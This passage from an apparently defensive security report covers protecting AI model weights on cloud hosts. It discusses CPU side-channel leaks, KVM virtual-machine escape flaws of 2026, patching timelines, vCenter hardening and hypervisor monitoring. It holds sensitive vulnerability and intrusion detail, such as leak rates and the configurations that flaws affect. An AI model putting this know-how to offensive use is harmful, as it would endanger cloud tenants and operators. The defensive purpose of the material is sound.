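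Linux now makes the processor discard its predictions before control passes from a guest to a program such as QEMU. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%, and the researchers also describe the impact as minimal. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing mitigations can address the problem. Operators should still check that the fix is active. If each core runs two threads, the Linux documentation also calls for a setting that stops one thread from influencing the other's predictions.

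L1TF Reloaded is closer to the kind of attack a developer on a shared host should fear. It revives L1 Terminal Fault, a 2018 flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation, which cloud providers thought they had dealt with in software. Hertogh and colleagues tested it on Google's and Amazon's production clouds, with permission and on hosts that held only their own guests. On Google Cloud, one guest recovered the private key of a web server in another guest in 25 of 28 runs. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, though times varied greatly. Most of that time was spent on preparation, and reading the key took about 24 minutes. Ten further runs with heavy traffic on the host all succeeded.

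Neither company's monitoring detected anything over several months. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had ever given.

On AWS, the same flaw exposed only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. AWS keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's address space, so a leak through the hypervisor can't reach it. Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* states that guest data on Amazon's Nitro system is not at risk. The tests by Hertogh and colleagues largely support this, but they did not cover every place where fragments of guest data might remain, such as input and output buffers. This is unusually good evidence about providers' isolation, because outsiders tried the same attack on two clouds and got very different results.

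Linux has since removed the hypervisor code that made the leak possible, and both companies have installed the change. Google also added address space isolation, which hides sensitive data from the hypervisor except when the hypervisor needs it. Hertogh and colleagues consider the overhead of this approach low. But providers avoid the measures that would completely stop the original flaw on old processors, because those measures slow the processors down too much.

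Hertogh and colleagues found that four of ten general-purpose Intel-based machine types at AWS, and four of twenty at Google, might use affected processors. Servers built for B200 GPUs have newer processors without this flaw, but the developer's small guests could still end up on older machines unless it chooses their machine type carefully.

The third leak undermines Safe RET, a Linux defence that gives AMD processors a harmless prediction just before they return from a function. Trujillo and Yan showed in *TONTOU* that an attacker could replace that prediction before the processor used it. On a Zen 2 machine, they read the memory of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they also found the file that holds the system's password hashes.

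The attacker in this test was an ordinary program on the same operating system, so the work does not show a leak between guests. It could still matter to clouds, because the Linux kernel documentation's *Speculative Return Stack Overflow (SRSO)* page presents Safe RET as a defence for the guest-host boundary too, and Trujillo and Yan list cloud providers among those affected. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that the researchers worked with AMD to warn those providers in advance.

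AMD's August 6 bulletin, *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected but reports a demonstration only on Zen 1 and Zen 2. According to The Hacker News (2026), a Linux fix dates from June 2, but the flaw has no CVE number and the bulletin names no kernel version. An operator that tracks patches by CVE number would miss the fix. AMD has not published a figure for the fix's effect on speed. Clearing all predictions every time a program enters the kernel is a less targeted alternative, but it would slow the system significantly, according to Trujillo and Yan.

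They also caused wrong predictions on Intel processors but did not go as far as leaking data there. Intel plans no further guidance.

Some leaks get no new fix. Another August bulletin from AMD (2026) describes a side channel in all Zen processors and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. A developer on a shared host has to do this in its own software, because the provider can't do it from outside the guest.

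### Why keys are at more risk than weights

The example model takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. At the rates researchers have measured, reading it would take centuries at best.

| Leak | Processors | What the test showed | Measured rate | Repair and its cost | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape | AMD Zen 1 to 5; several Intel generations | A guest read a host program | 32 bytes/s | Clear predictions on leaving the guest; about 1% typically | About 990 years |
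| AMD Safe RET | AMD lists Zen 1 to 4; shown on Zen 1 and 2 | A program read its own machine's kernel | 5.47 bytes/s | Linux patch; no published figure | About 5,800 years |
| L1TF Reloaded | Intel up to Coffee Lake | A guest read another guest | About 1 byte/s | Linux patch and hidden guest memory; low, in the researchers' judgement | About 32,000 years |

These are best-case times for the attacker, since they assume that there are no errors or interruptions and that the weights stay in main memory. Once the server has loaded them, the weights that the model uses are in GPU memory, which none of these tests reached. Even a leak a thousand times faster than VMScape would take about a year.

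A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long. At the measured rates, VMScape would leak the key in one second, the Safe RET leak in about six seconds and L1TF Reloaded in about half a minute. Real attacks take longer because the attacker must first find the key and then correct errors. On Google Cloud, about half the bytes came out wrong at the chosen speed, so the 256 bytes that Hertogh and colleagues needed took 24 minutes to leak instead of about four. Including the search, the attack still took less than a day on average.

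Login credentials are just as small. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' small programs inside a single process. The attack read a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times faster than an earlier attack. Programs in one process are much less isolated from each other than virtual machines are, so this speed doesn't apply to attacks between virtual machines.

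An attacker who obtains the key to the weights still needs the encrypted file, but one who obtains the right administrator's credentials may be able to download the whole terabyte through the storage service at ordinary network speed and decrypt it too. The small guests that handle keys and logins therefore most need protection from neighbours, and a developer who can afford only a few dedicated hosts should put those guests on them first. Short-lived credentials also help, because a thief has little time to use a token that expires in an hour.

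### Sharing a GPU

The leaks above involve the server's main processor. GPUs are shared through separate mechanisms, and a provider may give a customer a private processor core but only part of a GPU.

With time-slicing, several workloads take turns on one GPU. Nvidia offers the simplest version for Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster. In this version, the hardware does not divide the memory among the workloads, and a fault in one can crash the others. Nvidia's version for virtual machines gives each guest a fixed share of memory, but the guests still take turns on the same cores. Time-slicing suits one team's test jobs but is a poor choice for tenants who don't trust each other.

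Hardware partitions separate customers much better, but not completely. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores, memory and share of the cache. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that the partitions still shared a cache for memory addresses, and used it to pass messages between them. This required a cooperating program in each partition, so it falls short of stealing a neighbour's data.

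With whole-GPU assignment, nobody else uses the chip while the developer has it, but the provider must still clear the GPU's memory and check its firmware before the next customer arrives. The links between GPUs can also remain shared, and Jain and colleagues warn that another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed fabric might be able to reach a neighbour's memory. A developer that rents four of a server's eight GPUs depends on the provider to divide that fabric correctly. Renting all eight removes the problem inside the server, but some newer systems connect 72 GPUs across a rack, and a developer that rents only some of those has the same problem.

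Sharing a GPU is hardly practical for the example model, because its weights occupy 125 of the 183 GB on every GPU, more than any partition smaller than the full chip provides. Whole GPUs are also safer for a smaller, experimental model if its weights are worth protecting, even if it would fit on a cheap partition.

### Choosing

The table below assumes whole-GPU assignment. Its last column is a judgement about which developers each option suits. A developer can also mix options, for example by keeping guests that handle keys on dedicated hosts and unimportant workloads on shared ones.

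| Option | Other tenants | Management plane | Staff and hardware | Money and flexibility | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host | Open; depends on the provider's isolation | Open, at the provider | Open, at the provider | Cheapest; add or drop guests at will | Work without valuable weights or keys |
| Dedicated host | Closed; escapes from the developer's own guests remain | Open, at the provider | Open, at the provider | Modest surcharge; pay for idle capacity | Key-handling guests, and weights if the developer trusts the provider |
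| Bare-metal server | Closed, apart from traces left by earlier customers | Moves largely to the developer; the provider keeps remote control of the hardware | Open, at the provider | Similar rent; needs skilled staff | Developers able to secure and monitor their own hypervisor |
| Separate facility | Closed | Moves to the developer | Moves to the developer's staff and suppliers | Very high initial cost; slow to expand or shrink | The most valuable weights, if the developer can match a large cloud's security team |

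## Preventing and patching escapes from virtual machines

Even on a dedicated host, an intruder who takes over one of the developer's own guests may try to break out of it. Such a VM escape threatens the weights more directly than slow side channels do, because it can expose the host's entire main memory and may give the intruder full control of the host.

The intruders in the VMware cases did not need to escape from a virtual machine, but between July and November 2026 researchers published at least five ways to escape from guests on KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor.

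### What the hypervisor has to get right

A guest runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When it does something that could affect the rest of the machine, such as sending data to a device, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, which does the work for it. The hypervisor has to treat every address, length and setting from the guest as potentially malicious. It also has to keep each guest's memory table correct when memory is reassigned. Before it reuses a piece of memory, it must make sure that nothing still depends on the old contents. KVM failed to do this in three of the 2026 flaws (Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312) and relied on memory that it had already released.

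A minimal hypervisor could do all this with fairly little code. Real hypervisors need much more code because customers want guests that behave like complete computers, and most of the extra features have to handle input from the guest.

Device emulation is the oldest example. Guests need disks, network cards and other hardware, so QEMU or a similar program imitates these devices and interprets whatever the guest sends them. In 2015 researchers disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk drive, which few cloud customers were likely to need. DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015) notes that the American cloud provider ran QEMU under an access-control profile, which limits what an attacker can do on the host after taking over the emulator.

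A guest's network traffic usually passes through the host's Linux kernel. To save effort, the guest can leave a packet partly processed and attach a description of what the host still has to do. The PwnEscape flaw arose because the host kernel did not check this description properly. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from the makers of a Linux distribution, stresses that the fault is in the host's general networking code, not in KVM, and traces it to changes made in 2008 and 2010.

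Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Customers use it for things like emulators and test systems. The host must combine two layers of memory tables and track which layer is running. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, this forces KVM back onto older memory-management code that it otherwise avoids on modern processors. Code that few customers use probably also gets less testing. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes a September flaw on ARM64 processors that also depended on nested virtualization.

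Switching to another hypervisor does not eliminate the risk of escapes. In November 2026, *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (The Hacker News) reported two flaws in Xen, the main open-source alternative to KVM, that let a malicious guest read and change other guests' memory.

### The KVM flaws of 2026

Januscape became public on July 6. The vulnerability is 16 years old, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux KVM Hypervisor Escape Vulnerability*. The public test code only crashes the host, but the Ubuntu advisory *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) mentions reports of a version that takes full control of the host.

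Such a version is public for Zapscape. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)*, written for hosting companies that use VirtFusion's management software, warns that a customer with full rights in one guest could gain control of the host and every other guest on it.

PwnEscape came out of a contest held by Vercel, a web hosting company, for researchers to break out of its sandboxes, the small virtual machines that run customers' code. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the winning researcher read host memory from Vercel's live service, but crashed and took over hosts only in his own lab. Vercel said that nobody in the contest had shown access to a customer's files or secrets. In *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*, Cimpanu (2026) ranks the flaw above the year's earlier KVM escapes because it does not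 depend on a narrow configuration.

The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) explains that an untrusted guest can exploit Vghost only with an uncommon combination of virtual device settings. However, someone with an ordinary account on the host can often use it to gain full control.

The newest of the five, CVE-2026-99312, has no nickname. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) gives the fullest account.

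| Flaw | Access needed beforehand | Configurations affected | What was shown | Repair | Known use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape (July) | Full rights inside a guest | Intel and AMD hosts with nested virtualization | Guest crashed the host; reports of full takeover | Merged June 19; Ubuntu's packages still pending July 11 | None known in July (University of Wisconsin–Madison) |
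| Zapscape (August) | Full rights inside a guest | Nested virtualization; Intel hosts need a further memory setting | Guest took control of the host | Merged July 21; several distributions still unfixed August 8 | None mentioned by VirtFusion |
| PwnEscape (October) | Control of a guest | Most Intel and AMD hosts whose kernel handles guests' packets | Host memory read in a live service; crash and takeover in the lab | One kernel change, deliberately partial | None reported (The Hacker News) |
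| Vghost (October) | Control of a guest, or an account on the host | For guests, an uncommon virtual device setup | Guest took over the host's QEMU process | Released August 3 | No public sign (The Hacker News) |
| CVE-2026-99312 (November) | Full rights inside a guest | AMD hosts with nested virtualization | Host memory read in a live cloud; host memory changed in the lab | Merged November 2, released November 17 | None reported (The Hacker News) |

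Every public cloud customer has full rights inside the virtual machine it rents, so an escape that requires those rights does little to limit who can attempt it.

The last column is weak reassurance. Nobody has published guidance on detecting past attempts to exploit CVE-2026-99312, so an operator whose host had been attacked might have no evidence to report.

### CVE-2026-99312 from the operator's side

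Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Terra Security, rented a virtual machine from DigitalOcean and used it to read about 127 GB of the host's memory. On a shared host, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. He reported the flaw through DigitalOcean's bug bounty programme. To test whether a virtual machine could also change host memory, the researchers used their own server, which had no customers on it, and the virtual machine altered 32 bytes of the host's running kernel.

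127 GB is about an eighth of the example model's weights. The test did not involve GPU memory, but main memory also holds the keys that decrypt the weights.

The flaw was almost four years old. Kernel developers created it in 2022, when they released a security fix for a different fault in nested virtualization and overlooked a related setting. It affected only AMD hosts, and many of the cloud providers that the researchers surveyed were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualization on those machines. But KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* points out that the kernel's CVE record gives "on" as the default for nested virtualization on AMD, so an operator who never changed that default could well be exposed.

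The dates divide the exposure into several periods.

| Period | Dates | Length | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw present, maintainers unaware | 2022 to October 21, 2026 | Just under four years | Nothing specific; hosts without nested virtualization were safe |
| Maintainers informed, no repair yet | October 21 to November 2 | 12 days | The same, unless someone warned the operator privately |
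| Repair in the public source code, no release | November 2 to 17 | 15 days | Notice the change and build a kernel with it |
| Release out, flaw not yet publicised | November 17 to 18 | 1 day | Install the release |
| Flaw public, Debian's stable releases still unfixed | November 18 to at least 21 | At least 3 days | Switch off nested virtualization or use another kernel |

The release came 27 days after the flaw was reported to the maintainers. The last 15 of those days deserve the most attention, because the repair was already public but most operators had no packaged kernel to install. A skilled attacker who reads kernel changes could have recognised the repair and worked backwards to the flaw. An operator that allows itself 14 days to patch after each release would have finished on December 1, 13 days after the flaw became public and 29 days after the repair did.

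Linux distributions, the packaged versions that most operators install, added a further delay. On November 20, Elektronyk reported in the Czech news item *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* that distributions had no repaired kernels yet, and advised readers to turn off nested virtualization. Debian 13 has since received the repair. Debian's *CVE-2026-46131*, a tracking page for another KVM flaw, lists kernel 6.12.118, one of the repaired versions, as the security update for Debian 13.

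DigitalOcean patched its hosts with a live patch, which changes a running kernel without a restart, and told customers they did not need to do anything.

Raters disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The kernel's CVE team scored it 8.8 out of 10, and DigitalOcean treated it as critical. Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because it believed an attacker could only disrupt service. KBY Technologies, which also found a score of 5.5 in the press, argues that the low scores reflect how few machines are exposed and are a poor guide to the damage on those that are. That is a fair explanation of the press score, but Red Hat's view is harder to defend because a guest had by then read a production host's memory.

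A developer that quickly patches only "critical" flaws, those scoring 9 or more, would have rushed to patch PwnEscape, at 9.3, but put off CVE-2026-99312 and Zapscape, which scores 7.0 despite public code that takes over the host. To protect weights, it makes more sense to prioritize any flaw that an untrusted guest can reach on a host that holds weights or keys, almost regardless of its score.

### Giving guests less to attack

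Patching can shorten only the last few weeks of exposure. For CVE-2026-99312, perfect patching would have reduced exposure by about 2% of the time the flaw existed. An operator that had switched off nested virtualization in 2022 would have been safe from it throughout. Against state-backed attackers, who may know of a flaw years before the maintainers do, this kind of preparation probably matters more than fast patching.

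The developer should first list every host that accepts untrusted guests. These include other customers' guests, as well as the developer's own guests if they face the internet, build software from outside code or run programs written by an AI model, because an attacker may end up controlling them. For each host, the list should record the processor maker, the kernel version, the nested virtualization setting, and whether weights or keys are ever on the machine. Hosts that appear to run no virtual machines should also be checked. Arnold warns that installed services may let ordinary users start one, and that containers with special privileges may be able to as well. The developer can then move untrusted guests away from hosts with weights, which helps even against undiscovered flaws.

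Operators can also turn off nested virtualization, which current kernels enable by default for both Intel and AMD, according to VirtFusion. A server that only runs a model has no obvious use for it. The setting can't change while guests are running, so in practice the operator edits the configuration and restarts the host. Afterwards, the file `/sys/module/kvm_amd/parameters/nested`, or its `kvm_intel` equivalent, shows the value in force, where 0 or N means off. VirtFusion recommends this check because a boot option can override the configuration file. If a patched kernel is already available, the same restart can load it.

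Some operators can't disable nested virtualization. According to Levrard's *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (2026), OVHcloud, a French cloud company, needed it to move guests between hosts and did not know which customers relied on it. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) describes disabling it as a temporary hotfix that was impossible on some setups. But Talos users had no patched image to install on the day Januscape became public, so this hotfix was their only option. A developer with its own cluster is better placed than these companies because it can find out which of its guests need nested virtualization.

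Switching it off blocks the main route for Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312 but does nothing against PwnEscape or Vghost, so the operator should also reduce the number of emulated devices. A guest that serves a model needs its GPUs, a network connection and some storage, but not a floppy drive, a sound card or a virtual display. Removing a device from the guest's settings is sometimes not enough. In VENOM's case, the faulty code could stay active even when an administrator had disabled the floppy drive, so an emulator built without the unwanted devices is safer. The same applies to unusual options such as the virtual device setup behind Vghost. An access-control profile around the emulator gives some protection if a flaw remains.

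Small virtual machine monitors take this idea further. A virtual machine monitor is the program on the host that starts a guest and supplies its devices. QEMU can imitate decades of hardware, while Amazon's Firecracker supplies only a handful of simple devices, which removes a lot of code that a guest could attack. Vercel runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker machine, but it was still vulnerable to PwnEscape, which attacked the host's kernel. Firecracker relies on that kernel just as QEMU does. The finder considered Vercel's sandbox better protected than the industry norm and found nothing wrong with its configuration.

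A model server needs a virtual machine monitor that supports GPU passthrough, and some small monitors don't. Small monitors are still worth using for the guests that handle keys and logins.

### Patching a fleet

In *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* (2026), DigitalOcean describes how it dealt with Januscape and then with the AMD Safe RET leak. The company is reporting its own success, but it gives dates and admits to delays.

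Public attack code for Januscape appeared at about 11:30 pm on July 6. By 12:41 am, engineers had a live patch working on a test host. They then tested it in a staging environment, deployed it to 1% of production, and expanded to thousands of hosts within about 48 hours.

A few hundred hosts took much longer because they ran an older kernel, 5.10, which had no official fix. The engineers wrote a live patch from scratch, and it passed its first tests. But DigitalOcean did not want to risk an unproven change on those machines, so it decided to move the guests to other servers and rebuild the hosts with a newer system. It had too few spare servers to do this quickly, and at the normal pace the job would have taken three and a half weeks. DigitalOcean borrowed machines from another pool, put idle ones back to work and nearly tripled the number of hosts it emptied at once. Meanwhile, the live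 patch proved reliable in testing, and it reached the remaining hosts on July 14, eight days after disclosure.

Those hosts waited longest to be patched, although they belonged to the company's dedicated fleet, whose customers the company says expect the most isolation. A developer that pays for dedicated machines should therefore ask which kernel the machines run.

DigitalOcean could not live-patch Safe RET because the compiler had copied the affected code into many places, leaving no single function to replace. About 1,600 hosts in twelve regions therefore needed a new kernel and a restart. DigitalOcean learned of the flaw privately in late July and put the new kernel on every host in advance. It then emptied, restarted and checked the hosts from July 31 to August 5, finishing two-thirds in the first three days. AMD published its bulletin on August 6, so without the private warning, DigitalOcean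 would have started this work after the details were public.

OVHcloud instead responded to Januscape by restarting all of its tens of thousands of hosts, which ran about a million virtual machines. It rejected live patching because a kernel that permits it is less hardened and makes tampering harder to detect, and moving every guest would have taken months. Before the restarts began, the company installed the repaired kernel on all hosts, so that a host would come back repaired even if an attacker crashed it first. It did not ask customers for permission to restart, and it finished on the eleventh day.

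Some guests failed to start again after the restarts because two services conflicted. Monitoring also found corrupted data on several guests, probably because a forced restart had interrupted a disk write. OVHcloud then gave guests 60 seconds to shut down. On the first night, 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts did not come back up on their own. The company had planned for hardware failures and would pause a wave of restarts once 5 hosts had failed, or 15 in the largest regions. It also tried never to restart two hosts at once if they served the same customer project.

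DigitalOcean's approach was faster and disrupted customers less, but it depends on having engineers who can write kernel patches at any hour. OVHcloud's objection to live patching is reasonable for hosts that rarely change, including many model servers. A developer with a few dozen servers can probably avoid the choice by restarting them all within a day or two. Claranet (2026), a smaller IT services company, reports that it patched Januscape without downtime.

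If no repair exists for a host, its guests have to move. DigitalOcean's *Live Migrations* explains the usual method: software picks another physical machine with room for the guest and transfers the guest while it runs. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) shows how Akamai, another cloud company, uses this method for routine updates. Akamai keeps a spare host with the new software, moves guests onto it, and then updates the host they left.

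A guest with eight GPUs is much harder to move while it runs, because the hypervisor would also have to transfer the GPUs' state. In the example cluster, the developer would instead start the model on a patched server, send new users there and shut down the old server once its conversations end. Suppose the cluster has 40 servers plus two patched spares, and each replacement takes an hour. Replacing two servers at a time would take 20 hours. Without spares, the developer would have to turn users away or leave some servers vulnerable for longer, so spare GPU servers are partly a security expense.

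The last step is to confirm which kernel each host is running. Installing a kernel package doesn't change the running kernel until the host restarts, and on a large fleet some restarts fail. The command `uname -r` prints the running version. For CVE-2026-99312, the first fixed versions are 6.12.118, 6.18.64 and 7.3.5. For Vghost, they include 5.10.265, 5.15.216, 6.1.183 and 6.6.152. Distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without changing to the new version number, so the operator should compare the result with the distribution's advisory. A live patch needs a separate check, since it leaves the version unchanged and is lost if the host restarts into the old kernel. The operator should also check PwnEscape again later, because the developer who wrote its fix described it as only "a defence in depth measure" and pointed to a fuller check that could follow.

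A developer that rents virtual machines can take almost none of these measures on the hosts that run them. It can still ask the provider whether those hosts allow nested virtualization, how many days after Januscape was disclosed the last host was patched, and whether the provider receives private warnings about vulnerabilities.

### How short should the deadline be?

AI tools now help both attackers and defenders find such flaws faster. DigitalOcean expects less warning next time and wants to be able to update its entire fleet "at a moment's notice". Monthly patching is now too slow for hosts that run untrusted guests.

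The starting point of a patching deadline matters as much as its length. Most organisations count from the day a flaw gets a public advisory, but the repair for Januscape was in the public source code 17 days before disclosure, and the repair for Vghost was public 70 days before Tencent, whose researchers found the flaw, published the details. An attacker with good tools could have been studying the change for weeks by then. An operator that runs its own hypervisor should therefore watch changes to KVM and the kernel's networking code, and start the deadline when a security-relevant repair appears there. This takes skill because kernel developers do not always label such changes clearly, though AI tools can help the defender too.

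A reasonable target for hosts that hold weights or keys and also run untrusted guests would be to switch off the vulnerable feature or move the untrusted guests within a day, and to run a repaired kernel within a week. DigitalOcean and OVHcloud needed 8 and 11 days for Januscape, but they had thousands of hosts and could not see what their customers needed. A developer with dozens of hosts and full knowledge of its guests should be able to finish within a week. Hosts that run only trusted guests can wait longer, although waiting is no longer justified if an intruder gets into one of those guests.

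Patching much faster is risky. OVHcloud's forced restarts probably corrupted data, and DigitalOcean held back a patch that seemed to work, because nobody had tested it enough. CVE-2026-99312 itself came from an incomplete security fix. A one-day deadline for every kernel patch would push operators to install little-reviewed changes on the machines where mistakes matter most. Temporarily switching off a feature is much easier to reverse, so the shortest deadlines should apply to that step, and operators should then have enough time to test the new kernel on a few hosts.

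## Guarding the management servers and removing an intruder

Even perfect patching does little against an intruder who logs in as an administrator. Broadcom's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor to vSphere*, the vendor's advice to its customers, attributes the BRICKSTORM intrusions to stolen credentials, not to a flaw in vCenter or ESXi. But it later calls unpatched flaws and compromised edge devices "the real vulnerabilities", so a developer should plan for these as well as for stolen credentials. Most official guidance concerns VMware, but the same steps make sense for a cluster that runs KVM.

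### Hardening the management plane

Securing administrators' identities comes first, because every later step depends on knowing who is an administrator. Many companies connect vCenter to Active Directory, the Microsoft directory that holds employee accounts, so whoever controls the directory can control the hosts. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes a criminal group, UNC3944, that phoned help desks, impersonated employees and got administrators' passwords reset. If the few people who run the hypervisors have a separate directory, control of the employee directory no longer gives control of the hosts. The help desk should have no power over the separate directory, and Mandiant recommends that password resets for such accounts require an identity check in person or something equally strong. Separation also helps with repairs. Carrera points out that many organisations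 run their directory servers as guests on the same cluster that administrators need those servers to log in to. If an attacker disables that cluster's network, the administrators can't log in to fix it.

The next step is phishing-resistant sign-in, usually with a hardware security key. The key ties its response to the website's address, so a response captured by a fake login page won't work on the real one. Mandiant recommends connecting vCenter to an identity provider (a service that handles logins for other systems) that supports these keys. Using the company-wide provider would undo the first step, so the developer needs a separate one for its infrastructure. vCenter's built-in `administrator@vsphere.local` account can't use modern multi-factor authentication. Carrera would keep that account's password in a vault for emergencies, and any login with it should set off an alarm.

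Strong sign-in doesn't help when an attacker can bypass the login. Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0006* (2026) lists two vCenter flaws, both scoring 9.8, that an attacker needs only network access to exploit, and offers no workaround for either. Attackers exploited one of them, CVE-2026-59310, in August. The Hacker News (2026) reports that QUIRSO, a German security company, discovered the attacks while responding to an incident. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), a notice about the victims QUIRSO identified, links to a count of 361 addresses in 47 countries.

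Administrators should therefore reach the management servers only from dedicated workstations, which they never use for email or browsing, over a network with no route from the offices or the guests. Carrera would also block the management server's outgoing connections, except to a few necessary systems such as the update and log servers. A separate firewall should enforce these rules, because vCenter's own firewall doesn't record the connections it refuses, and an intruder who controls vCenter can switch it off. Rapid7 cautions that keeping vCenter on an internal network does not stop an attacker who is already inside the organisation, so the workstations have to be the only way in. Restricting access in this way works against both stolen passwords and unknown flaws, so a developer that can take only one of these steps this week should probably take this one.

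Snapshots, clones and exports need their own controls because each can copy a guest's disk, with all the passwords and keys on it, while looking like routine work. Carrera advises moving the right to clone and export from ordinary administrator roles to a restricted emergency account. One bribed or impersonated administrator could still misuse that account, so the password vault should release the account's password only after a second person approves. CISA's list of 152 countermeasures includes approval by several administrators, though for access policies rather than snapshots.

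An intruder with full control of a host can ignore such permissions. Carrera therefore recommends encrypting the most sensitive guests with keys from a separate key server, so that a copied disk can't be read without the key. The guests that serve the model need no backups, because the developer can recreate them from stored software and weights. The developer can therefore forbid snapshots of these guests and treat any that appears as a sign of a possible intrusion.

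Backup tools, scanners and other programs log in through service accounts, which often have broad rights and no second factor. In the intrusion that CISA investigated, the intruders used two service accounts before they obtained the IT supplier's credentials. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre advise giving these accounts only the permissions they need and monitoring them closely. Service accounts behave predictably, so a scanner's account that becomes active at an unusual hour stands out. vCenter manages each ESXi host through a service account called `vpxuser`. Since version 8.0, administrators have been able to remove this account's command-line access, which makes it harder for an intruder to get from a compromised vCenter into the hosts. Suppliers should have named accounts that work only during an agreed maintenance window, and should connect through the developer's own workstations.

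Finally, hosts should start and run only signed software. Secure Boot checks the signatures of startup programs, and Sophos recommends using it with a setting that makes ESXi run only programs from signed packages. Both make it harder for an intruder to leave a backdoor that survives a restart. In one of Mandiant's examples, an intruder turns the ESXi setting off, so the developer should also watch for changes to it.

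### Watching hosts that cannot run endpoint security

Securelist's *ESXi ransomware*, a November 2026 article by the security company Kaspersky, still calls the hypervisor layer difficult to monitor. Defenders have to combine several partial methods.

VMware has three main kinds of logs. vCenter's events record administrators' actions, such as logging in or cloning a virtual machine. The hosts' standard logs cover daily operation. Their audit records, which are off by default, cover security-related actions in more detail. In Mandiant's example, an intruder tries to run malware on a host. The standard log contains only the commands the intruder typed. The audit record also contains the address the intruder logged in from, and shows that the malware failed to run but a command to disable a protection succeeded.

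Because intruders clear logs, every entry should be sent immediately to a separate log server. By default, vCenter keeps its most detailed record of commands on its own disk, so the developer has to turn on forwarding. The hypervisor's administrators should have no rights on the log server, or an intruder with one stolen account could alter both copies of the logs. Log software needs patching too, since CVE-2026-59310 is a flaw in vCenter's log-handling component.

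Carrera recommends keeping logs for 400 days, a week longer than the BRICKSTORM intruders' average stay. That leaves too little margin, because if an intruder stayed longer, the developer might not be able to see how they got in. Two years seems a safer minimum, and the extra storage costs little compared with a GPU server.

Comparing independent records can reveal what one log leaves out. When an administrator clones a guest, there should be an approved request, a vCenter event, an entry on the host and a new file in the storage system. If only the file exists, someone may have bypassed the management server or deleted its records. This comparison could have helped against CVE-2026-41709, which kept some operations out of the hosts' logs. Carrera suggests a similar check for vCenter's system files, in which a program compares each file's fingerprint with a clean set of fingerprints every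 six hours. A copy of the clean set should be kept on another machine, where an intruder can't replace it.

Inventories of virtual machines and snapshots should draw on the hosts and the storage system as well as vCenter, because WARP PANDA's hidden machines did not appear in vCenter's list. CISA, NSA and the Cyber Centre refer readers to VirtualGHOST, a CrowdStrike script that looks for unregistered virtual machines.

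Network equipment outside the hosts can record which machines communicate and how much data they exchange, and controlling a hypervisor does not let an intruder edit those records. CISA's *ESXiArgs Ransomware Virtual Machine Recovery Guidance* recommends reviewing the traffic of both hosts and guests. A management server should connect to so few destinations that any new one deserves investigation.

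Measured boot records what a host loaded when it started. It relies on a TPM, a small security chip. Before each startup component runs, the previous one calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes, and sends it to the chip. The chip combines it with what it already holds:

`new value = hash(old value + component's fingerprint)`

The plus sign means that the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to this chain but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered component changes the result until the next restart. The chip signs the result, and another server compares it with the value expected from a clean host. Measured boot therefore detects an old, signed version with a known flaw, which Secure Boot would accept. The comparing server should be outside the management plane, because an intruder who controlled that server could mark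 every host as clean. Key release depends on the same kind of signed report, called attestation.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs sent off the host | Logins, clones, changed settings | Actions the software does not log; anything after an intruder stops the forwarding |
| Comparison of records | Actions that bypassed the management server | An intruder who uses a properly approved request |
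| File fingerprints | Altered startup files and programs | Malware that exists only in memory; changes made before the clean set |
| Inventories | Hidden machines, forgotten snapshots | Anything created and deleted between two checks |
| Network monitoring | New destinations, unusual volumes | Traffic between guests on one host; data hidden in permitted connections |
| Measured boot | Altered firmware, boot loader or hypervisor | Changes made after startup; misuse of valid credentials |

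Regular restarts make measured boot more useful, because a host that has run for 300 days has a 300-day-old measurement. Inventories can also miss changes made between checks. According to Carrera, intruders created accounts, used them to install backdoors and deleted them within about 13 minutes, so a nightly list of accounts would have looked normal.

Logs that show nothing suspicious are weak evidence of safety, partly because the monitoring may have broken without anyone noticing. The developer should set an alarm for any host that stops sending logs. It can also have someone take a harmless snapshot every month, without warning the staff on duty, to see whether they notice.

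### Removing an intruder

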